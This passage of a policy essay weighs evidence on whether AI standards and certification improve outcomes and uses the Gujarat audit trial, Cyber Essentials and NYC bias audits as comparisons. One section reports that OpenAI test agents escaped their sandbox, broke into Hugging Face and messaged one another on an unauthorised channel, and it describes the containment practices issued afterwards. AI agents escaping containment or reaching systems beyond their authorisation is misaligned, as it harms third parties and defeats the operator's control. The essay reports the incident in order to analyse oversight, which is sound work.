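Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released their draft on 4 June. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to explain whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. They would also have to describe how they protect unreleased models from theft and respond to serious incidents. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

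The draft would require each developer to disclose the thresholds it used to judge a risk, but would let the developer choose them. The AI RMF treats risk tolerance similarly, but without required publication or fines. Publication would be an improvement because outsiders could compare companies' thresholds and notice if a company quietly loosened its own.

For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. It would not override laws on the use of AI, so Texas and Colorado could probably still regulate much of what they do now. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that this would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

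A separate bill by Obernolte would give NIST's AI centre a permanent basis in law. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, compared with up to $10 million in 2026. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. The committee also approved bills directing NIST to develop voluntary resources for documenting AI models and a voluntary programme for tracking flaws. These measures would produce more advice and testing, but companies would not have to use either.

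Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, went further on 7 October. Her plan, as described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), would have NIST set safety standards for frontier models, government and outside testers test the models continuously, and independent auditors confirm compliance. Earlier in the year, she had co-sponsored a bill that would have NIST develop only voluntary testing standards.

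Cantwell's plan is the only one of the three that could create a federal AI standard that a company can fail. It would also turn NIST, which has mostly written advice, into a body that writes binding rules for companies. But her office had not decided how to enforce the standards, and an aide said civil and criminal penalties were both options. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that a federal framework would help only if it replaced the patchwork of state laws.

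### Should private bodies write binding rules?

Critics object that standards bodies are not accountable to elected officials. A committee that defines adequate testing for hiring software makes a decision about fairness, but job applicants have no vote on the committee and may struggle to follow its work. Legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius made this argument about the EU's draft AI Act in 2021. They expected standards bodies, which had little experience with fundamental rights, to do much of the real rule-making.

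Defenders reply that legislators keep the final say. A standard has no legal force until a public authority gives it some, and the authority can refuse. In the EU, the Commission can decline to list a standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to one. If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission can write "common specifications" instead. In *James Elliott*, the Court of Justice treated a harmonised standard as EU law partly because of the Commission's control over the process.

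American constitutional law makes a similar distinction. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers and miners set hours and wages for others in the industry. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a scheme in which a private company helps calculate the fees that telephone companies pay, reasoning that a federal agency makes the final decision.

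The reply is convincing when an authority approves a fixed text. Federal regulations can incorporate only a specific edition of a standard, so a later edition has no legal force until the agency incorporates it too. The reply is less convincing for Texas, which automatically accepts the latest version of NIST's profile. But NIST is a public agency, and the profile matters only to companies that want to use it as a defence. The objection would be stronger if a state required every company to follow whatever a private body published next.

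Formal control also gives an authority less power if it depends on the people it controls. The EU's legislators postponed the August 2026 date largely because JTC 21 was late, although they could have kept it and let companies work from the text of the AI Act. The committee had no power to postpone a law, but its delay had nearly that effect. The Commission could have tried to write common specifications instead, but it would have needed much of the same expertise.

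Legislatures have good reason to leave some technical decisions to a standards committee. Few legislators know how many test cases are needed to estimate an error rate reliably, and a shared method saves each country from inventing its own. They have much less reason to let a committee decide how many people a system may wrongly reject. A legislature could set that limit itself and ask a standards body to define how to measure it. Texas, Colorado and the EU have all passed AI laws that set no such limit.

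## Have voluntary standards improved outcomes in other fields?

Voluntary standards have improved results in some fields, but the evidence is uneven. ISO has published management system standards on quality since 1987 and on the environment since 1996, so researchers have had time to study the organisations that adopted them. Certified safety management seems to cut workplace injuries by about a fifth. Studies of environmental certification have had mixed results, and a chemical industry programme without outside checks seems to have achieved nothing. In the best experiment on audits, conducted in the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported far more truthfully once the factories they audited no longer chose and paid them.

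### Why a simple comparison misleads

Suppose warehouses with a safety certificate have 4 injuries a year per 100 workers and those without one have 5. Certification may have prevented some injuries, but owners who already ran safe warehouses may also have been more willing to apply, since they had less to fix. Researchers call this a selection effect, and it could explain the whole gap.

Selection can also hide a real benefit. Nemati, Zheng and Hu point out in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance* that heavily polluting plants may seek a certificate to reduce public pressure and attract fewer inspections. Certified plants could then pollute more than uncertified ones even if certification had made each of them cleaner.

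Matching partly solves the problem. Researchers pair each certified warehouse with an uncertified one that has a similar size, industry and injury record. If there are too many characteristics to match one by one, researchers can combine them into a propensity score, which estimates how likely each warehouse was to seek a certificate. But they can match only on characteristics they have data on, and few databases record how much a manager cares about safety.

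A method called difference-in-differences compares how much two groups change over time, which can remove differences between them that stay constant. Suppose certified warehouses went from 5 injuries to 4, while similar uncertified ones went from 5.5 to 5. The certified group improved by 1 and the uncertified group by 0.5, so researchers would credit the certificate with the extra 0.5, which is half of the final gap between the groups. The method assumes that both groups would have improved equally without certification. This assumption fails if, say, a new manager replaces dangerous machinery and applies for a certificate in the same year.

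In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the treatment, so the groups differ at the start only by chance. Such trials are rare for voluntary standards because they would require some firms to get certified, and those firms' certification would no longer be voluntary.

### Quality, environmental and safety certificates

ISO 9001, on quality management, is the best-known management system standard. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted it with similar companies that hadn't, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, jobs and pay.

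These are benefits to owners and workers, and they don't show whether customers got better products. Matching may also have missed differences in companies' prospects before they adopted the standard. A company that expects to be in business for another ten years has more reason to pay for a certificate than one that is struggling, so better prospects may explain some of the difference in survival.

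The results for ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, are less consistent. In *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash analysed more than 3,000 US facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. They found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than others did, even after accounting for past emissions and compliance. Their companion study of about 3,700 facilities, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, found that joining ISO 14001 also improved compliance with government regulations.

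The "weak sword" in the first title refers to the standard's weak monitoring and sanctions. Potoski and Prakash think firms join anyway because certification lets them share in the programme's good reputation, which they would not get by making the same changes on their own.

*The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019) lists four studies from 2005 to 2015 that found no relationship between ISO 14001 and environmental performance. Nemati and colleagues suspected that the effect depends on how much a plant already pollutes, a possibility earlier studies had ignored. They therefore examined toxic releases from US makers of transportation equipment with a method that lets the effect vary with the level of pollution. To deal with selection, they used an instrumental variable, something that influences whether a plant gets certified but has no other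 link to its pollution. They concluded that encouraging certification might be an effective policy for large firms.

Some of the disagreement may come from firms that get the certificate without changing much. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, examined how thoroughly certified facilities implemented ISO 14001. According to Ferron Vilchez (2016), they found that firms that invested little in maintaining their systems did not perform significantly differently from firms without the standard. If half of all certified plants cut pollution by 20% and the other half did nothing, the average effect would be 10%, which a small study could easily miss.

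The most convincing evidence for a management system standard comes from workplace safety. OHSAS 18001, the basis for the later ISO 45001, required certain procedures but did not cap injuries, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does not cap error rates. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces.

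They found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. To separate this selection effect from the effect of certification, they combined matching with difference-in-differences. They estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

The certification records came from an association of certification bodies, according to *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace*, a page by the certification company Bureau Veritas. Their industry has an interest in the result, but these bodies did not supply the injury figures. The government gets those figures from employers, so a change in record-keeping could look like a change in safety. A good management system probably leads a company to record more of its injuries, in which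 case the true benefit would be larger than 20%.

Responsible Care, a programme of the US chemical industry, had worse results. The industry's trade association launched it in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes on safety and pollution, but in the early years no outsider checked that they did, and the association did not punish those that didn't. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, tracked chemical companies' toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 and found that members improved more slowly than non-members. It concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without paying for cleaner plants.

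### The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme

Cyber Essentials, which the UK government launched in 2014, is closer to a checklist than a management system standard. An organisation must use firewalls, configure its devices securely, control who has access, block malware and install security updates. For the basic certificate, it fills in a questionnaire that an assessor reviews. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of its systems. Both certificates last a year. Like CMMC in the United States, the scheme is a condition of some government contracts. In Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), 35% of users gave this as their main reason for first getting certified.

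The five controls appear to work against common attacks. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 analysis by Such and colleagues in which the controls mitigated 99% of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. That figure must include partial mitigation, because *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) gives the number completely mitigated as 131, or about 66%. In a 2019 study of 20 small and medium-sized companies, Such and colleagues identified 137 vulnerabilities, of which the controls fully mitigated 69% and partly mitigated another 29%. Both studies assessed the controls themselves, but a certified organisation may not apply them all properly.

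The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps run Cyber Essentials, compared organisations that had the same cyber insurance policy. Those with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than those without it. In an anniversary speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK minister Feryal Clark put the figure at 92% and said the government could now "prove" that the scheme improves security.

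Neither figure proves this. Suppose 1% of careful organisations and 10% of careless ones make an insurance claim each year, whether or not they have a certificate. If 95% of certified organisations are careful but only 30% of the others are, then 1.45% of certified organisations will make a claim, against 7.3% of the rest. Certified organisations would make about 80% fewer claims even though the certificate prevented none. The certificate's real effect is probably well above zero, because the controls block many common attacks, but the claims data do not show its size. An insurer could still use the certificate to set prices, because it only needs to know who is likely to claim.

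Pye Tait Consulting could not measure the effect either. It surveyed 606 current and former users and 516 organisations that had never held the certificate, but did not match the two groups in detail. It reached many users through the bodies that had certified them, and warned that this could bias the sample. It did not try to count attacks, because organisations may rarely experience them and may not want to disclose them.

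Among Cyber Essentials users, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection. But when Pye Tait Consulting asked how fully they would have adopted each control without the scheme, their average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. If they were right, certification changed little for them. Some probably overestimated what they would have done without it. One large business told interviewers that only Cyber Essentials had drawn its attention to 500 to 600 end-of-life machines.

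Some better evidence comes from a large wealth management company that asked more than 2,800 independent partner businesses to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* reports that security incidents fell by around 80%. Selection is less of a problem here because the company asked its whole network instead of relying on volunteers. But there was no comparison group, so other security improvements at the time may explain part of the fall.

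Even an effective scheme does little for a country if few organisations join. Fewer than 1% of eligible UK organisations held a certificate when the evaluation came out, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*.

Pye Tait Consulting's survey also included 53 organisations with a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, but not for Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, but it suggests that a company can have a certified process for managing security risks and still lack a basic safeguard.

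### The Gujarat audit trial

In most of these studies, firms that adopted a standard also chose and paid their own auditors, so it is hard to tell how much the audits mattered. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial that changed only the audits and kept the pollution limits the same.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. Under the ordinary system, the plant chose and paid the auditor. The system had safeguards on paper: audit teams needed technical qualifications and new approval every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their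 approval for filing false reports.

Audit prices suggested that the safeguards were not working. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so at least some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

The trial covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system for 2009 and 2010:

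| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Rechecks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, unannounced |

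Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent teams from the same colleges to a sample of plants in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. They could then compare the auditors' reports with the teams' measurements from about the same time.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre for suspended particulates, an air pollutant, but 59% of rechecks found levels above it. Auditors also tended to report readings just under the limit, which would let a plant pass without attracting attention.

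| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Audit readings for particulates at 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecks in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | About 0.09 |

(A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant, which allows researchers to average pollutants that have different units.)

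The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once, and these firms reported higher pollution at plants that had not chosen them than at plants that had, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Paying auditors for accuracy probably helped, because reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when those payments began. They doubt that higher fees alone would have achieved much, since an auditor could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. Rechecks would also be weaker if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

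The plants responded to the more truthful reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, survey teams measured pollution at plants in both groups and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average in the reformed group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The volume of waste water did not change, so the plants had not simply diluted their waste.

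But the share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, and that rise could also be due to chance. Biochemical oxygen demand, which measures how much oxygen the waste will use up in a river, helps explain how pollution could fall so much without more plants complying. The limit was 30 milligrams per litre, but plants that discharged without further treatment averaged 191, with a standard deviation of 203. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 61 milligrams, twice the limit, but the average plant would still be far above the limit.

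The dirtiest plants made almost all of the cuts, probably because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The average fall also depends partly on a few extreme readings in the ordinary group. The fall shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had a record of violations.

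Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. They warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if the colleges doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

### Which conditions hold for AI?

The rechecks in Gujarat worked because the limits were numerical and both teams measured the same pollutants in the same way. ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF contain no numerical limits, so a second auditor would have nothing to measure against unless a contract or law set a limit.

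If the benefits agency's contract set a 5% limit on delayed strong claims, an independent team could repeat the test on fresh claims, but it would need a lot of them. A model with a true rate of 5% could easily delay from 1 to 10 strong claims out of 100, so a small recheck could not show that the first tester had lied. In Gujarat, the researchers reduced this problem by averaging many readings for each auditor.

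AI auditing has not yet adopted Gujarat's other main reform, and companies still choose and pay their own certification bodies. The rules on auditors' competence and accreditation resemble the safeguards Gujarat already had when its auditors were inventing readings. AI certificates may still be more reliable than those audits, because a large certification body has a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues agree that auditors have better incentives in a market with a few large firms, but add that recent US experience suggests this is not enough without oversight.

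A government could copy the reform by collecting fees from AI companies and assigning auditors at random. An auditor may need months to understand a complex AI system, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for cases like this. The larger obstacle is that AI certification is voluntary. A company that disliked its assigned auditor could go without a certificate, whereas a factory in Gujarat that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity. Even with that threat, about 30% of the plants in the trial submitted no audit in a given year.

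Penalties also mattered, because accurate reports changed the behaviour of the plants that the regulator was likely to punish. Most companies that use AI in the United States face no comparable penalty for a bad test result. The EU's fines could have more effect once its delayed requirements for high-risk AI apply.

The safety certificates seem to have worked without a special penalty for certified firms, perhaps because injuries are expensive for the employer. Cyberattacks also hurt the organisation that failed to prevent them. Pollution mostly harms other people, which may be one reason the results for ISO 14001 are so mixed. Many harms from AI also fall mostly on other people. When screening software rejects a good applicant, the applicant misses out on a job, while the company that sold the software may never find out. Without outside pressure, a standard is more likely to work on problems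 that cost the company itself money, such as a chatbot that promises customers refunds they are not owed.

Another advantage of Cyber Essentials is that everyone knows what to do. Installing a security update fixes a known vulnerability, and the scheme's managers review the controls every year. AI developers have some dependable measures of this kind, such as restricting what an agent can access, but they have no short list of controls that would prevent most unfair or false outputs.

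Researchers could study the effects of safety and environmental certificates because US agencies collect data on injuries and toxic releases from both certified and uncertified workplaces. No agency collects comparable figures on how many people AI systems wrongly reject, delay or misinform, so it would be hard to tell whether an AI standard had improved outcomes.

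## What is known about the results of following AI standards?

No published study appears to show that organisations using the AI RMF or holding an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate have fewer AI failures, or better systems, than similar organisations that do neither. Research from 2025 and 2026 covers related questions, such as whether staff can apply the AI RMF's wording to their own jobs. ISO/IEC 42001 is only three years old, and few companies have held a certificate long enough to be studied, so the lack of evidence does not show that the standards fail.

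### Studies that come close

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) come closest to measuring the results of following AI standards, in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*. They took 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. They used automated text analysis to look for signs that each company had done what the EU's AI Act and data protection law, and the AI RMF, call for. Signs of continuous monitoring, which they link to the AI RMF, appeared in 9.4% of the incidents. In 57.5%, someone recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually after the harm had happened.

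These figures depend on what the incident reports mention, and a company may monitor its system carefully without any journalist writing about it. The sample also contains only failures, and the study did not record which companies had adopted the AI RMF, so it can't show whether adopters fail less often.

Mumtaz and colleagues rated 87.5% of the 24 incidents that companies detected themselves as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring rule, against 5.3% of the other 456. But they used how an incident was discovered as one of their signs of monitoring, so a company that found its own problem was already likely to get a good rating. They also caution that companies with internal monitoring may be better run.

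In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) tested the AI RMF on simulated staff at a consumer lender. They combined four job roles, two AI systems and three difficult situations, and scored 120 responses. The simulated staff generally understood their roles and turned the framework into local tasks. The framework fitted a conventional loan approval model better than it fitted an assistant built on a language model. These results are useful for revising the AI RMF, but the study involved no real borrowers.

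*CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI risks, cites work suggesting that ISO/IEC 42001 can improve how organisations govern AI. Better governance may well lead to fewer errors, but confirming this would require counting them.

### Certificate counts and testimonials

Even basic figures on adoption are incomplete. ISO's yearly survey counts valid certificates, and GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives totals for 16 standards, including about 1.47 million certificates for ISO 9001 and 97,000 for ISO/IEC 27001. It does not list ISO/IEC 42001. Later surveys may add it, but Mesopartner, a consultancy, points out that totals are hard to compare across years because important certification bodies take part in some years and not in others.

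CEPA, a think tank, reports that Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001. It also reports that the United Kingdom's accreditation service, UKAS, accredited its first certification body for the standard only in January 2026.

The AI RMF has no certificates, so its use can't be measured by counting them. A survey could ask companies whether they use it, but a company might answer yes after only reading the document or after working through all 72 subcategories.

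Much of the material on benefits comes from firms that sell certification. Bureau Veritas' *How ISO 42001 Helps Organizations Build Trust in AI* (2026) presents a testimonial from a client, the software company Siili Solutions, as demonstrating "real operational value". BSI, another certification body, tells potential customers that the standard helps prevent the unclear responsibilities that let incidents go undetected. BSI's claim is plausible, but neither firm has a reason to publicise clients that didn't benefit from certification.

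A study of older standards shows what better evidence might look like. UKAS's *The economic value of accredited management systems certification* (2026) linked the national database of accredited certificates to companies' financial records from 2005 to 2024. The data cover 34,583 firms certified to ISO 9001 and 14,060 certified to ISO 14001. UKAS has an interest in showing that certification pays, but researchers could use the same method for AI if they had a record of failures to link to the certificates.

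### New York City's bias audits

The closest field evidence comes from a law, New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the software. Like most of the AI testing standards, the law specifies what to calculate but doesn't set a passing score.

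The auditor calculates the share of each racial group and sex that the software selects, then divides it by the share for the most selected group. If the software selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.7. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but under Local Law 144 an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the software.

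For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as if they were looking for a job. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Only 11 had published both.

The law applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, and each employer judges this for itself. The students found no audit for about 95% of the employers, but these employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some might not use such software, or might give it too little weight for the law to apply. Others might have put the report where the students couldn't find it, or be ignoring the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

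Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that published no audit broke the law. The students could not determine from their search how many of the 391 employers the law covered. Assuming it covered all 18 that published audits, the share of covered employers with a published audit would be 45% if the law covered 40 employers and only 6% if it covered 300.

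The audits that employers publish may not be typical. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many hiring tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have good reason to withhold a bad result, because a rejected applicant could use it in court.

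*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later gathered 116 audits published by early November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This conflicts with the earlier figure less than it seems to, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios and is included in the 53% if any one of them is below 0.8.

Missing data were a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose software selects 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.9. If the software also rejected 100 applicants who did not state their sex, and all of them were women, the true ratio would be 0.6. When Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of worst-case assumption for each group in turn, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others,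 the share fell to 28%. A few audits had hardly any connection to real hiring, including some that used randomly generated scores.

The city did little to find such problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 audits and found at least 17 potential cases.

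The department relied on complaints to find violations. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints and was not an expert on AI or discrimination. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, 75% were misrouted and never reached the department. The lack of complaints, like the lack of published audits, was therefore poor evidence of whether employers were complying.

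The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve. But nobody knows whether the law has made hiring in New York fairer. Wright and colleagues argue that researchers cannot find out while employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A serious failure can also be informative, especially when the company publishes a detailed account. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability.

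The agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, gained access to parts of Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI describes this as an unintended result of the agents' attempts to solve the test. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out much of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Two work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research. They found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 had exchanged messages on a board OpenAI had not authorised, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking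 incident* (2026).

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The staff fixed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Within two days agents had found another way out. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

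#### Which standards and certificates applied?

General security standards covered much of what went wrong. ISO/IEC 27001 includes controls on separating test systems from live ones, monitoring networks and responding to incidents, and NIST has long published a guide to incident response, SP 800-61. But these documents mainly address attacks by people, and in this case the system being tested carried out the attack.

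Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the AI RMF explains how to contain an agent that tries to leave its test environment.

OpenAI has certificates for both ISO standards. StackPosture, a third-party tracker, appears to have listed the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on its *OpenAI* page by 10 June, a month before the break-in. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page, the management system certified under that standard covers its "consumer and business AI products and models". That might include GPT-5.6 Sol, but it might not include a research prototype that no customer would use. The description doesn't mention internal test environments.

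The scope of OpenAI's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is clearer. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists the developer API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, adds other products, such as Codex, but no research systems. The certificate that dealt most directly with the safeguards at issue therefore seems not to have covered the research systems where they failed.

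#### The ten practices of October 2026

In May 2026, two months before the break-in, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of SP 800-61 and new resources for model developers among the areas for future work.

Guidance written for AI agents came in October, when NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) groups them into five stages:

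| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Put technical controls in place; get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitors |
| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence; limit the activity and shut it down |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify the government; share information publicly |

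The agencies define a control incident as an incident in which an agent takes significant actions, without instructions from anyone, that compromise its operator's controls. They advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, to limit communication between agents to intended channels, and to hold drills. Several of these points match what went wrong at OpenAI. For example, the recovery practice is relevant to the decision to resume testing on 7 July.

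Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's plan also includes changes to how it trains its models.

#### What can one case show?

If OpenAI held its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in early July, the break-in proves that a certified company can have a serious AI failure. It also exposed a gap in the standards and showed how a company can receive several warnings without stopping a test. A committee could use this to write better requirements.

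The break-in doesn't show that the certificate was useless. The certificate may have prevented other failures, and nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without it. The case also doesn't show that the October practices would have contained the agents.

More cases like this would not show whether certification prevents incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic has had similar incidents and that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. Several of these companies hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but they also train the most capable agents. If only five companies in the world ran such tests and all five were certified, every escape would happen at a certified company, even if certification halved the number of escapes.

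### A study that would answer the question

Researchers could learn much more from an experiment. For example, a government could recruit suppliers of hiring software that do not yet have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and offer half of them, chosen by lottery, a free audit and help preparing for it. The other half would form the comparison group and get the same offer two years later.

Certification would remain voluntary, since any supplier could decline the offer. Researchers would compare all the suppliers that received the offer, including those that declined it, with those that did not receive it. Comparing only the certified suppliers with the rest would bring back the selection problem that weakens most studies of older standards.

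The main outcome should be each product's measured error rate. Independent testers would run the same hidden set of job applications through every product before the lottery and again two years later, and record how many qualified applicants each product rejects and how many unqualified ones it accepts. Comparing the results by sex and race would show whether any improvement reached all groups.

Suppose the products reject 10% of qualified applicants on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between suppliers, and certification lowers the average to 8%. The study would need about 100 suppliers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if every supplier offered certification got it and none in the comparison group did. More realistically, the offer might raise the certified share from 10% to 60%. The difference between the groups would then be half as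 large, and the study would need about 400 suppliers in each. Using the first round of tests as a baseline would reduce this number, but the government might still need to include several kinds of software to find enough suppliers.

A test of this kind would miss rare and serious failures, so researchers should also count incidents, which would require studying far more companies. If a typical company has one recorded incident every ten years, detecting a one-fifth drop in incidents would require observing about 1,800 companies in each group for two years.

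Today's incident records are not good enough for this. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined three public databases and found 9,001 incidents since 2016. They could match 1,901 of these to financial filings the companies involved had made before and after the incident. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the matched incidents. The databases rely heavily on news coverage, so they probably miss many failures at companies that few journalists follow.

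The study would therefore need to set one reporting rule for both groups. Each report would give the date, the product and version, the number of people affected, the severity of the harm and who discovered the problem. For certified suppliers, it would also state whether the certificate covered that product. Every supplier would have to report how many decisions its software made, because ten wrongful rejections among 1,000 applicants is a much higher rate than ten among a million. The October practices include a common definition of incidents involving agents, but the agencies left a severity scale for future work.

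Certified suppliers might record more of their incidents than other suppliers do, as may happen with workplace injuries. Researchers could check for this by comparing the suppliers' reports with complaints from employers and applicants. Funding for the research should come from someone who doesn't sell certificates or software.

A cheaper study could link certificate registers to the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, and use difference-in-differences to compare certified companies with similar ones that got their certificates later. Researchers could start this study now, but its results would be less convincing than those of a lottery, because large companies attract more news coverage and may also be more likely to seek a certificate.

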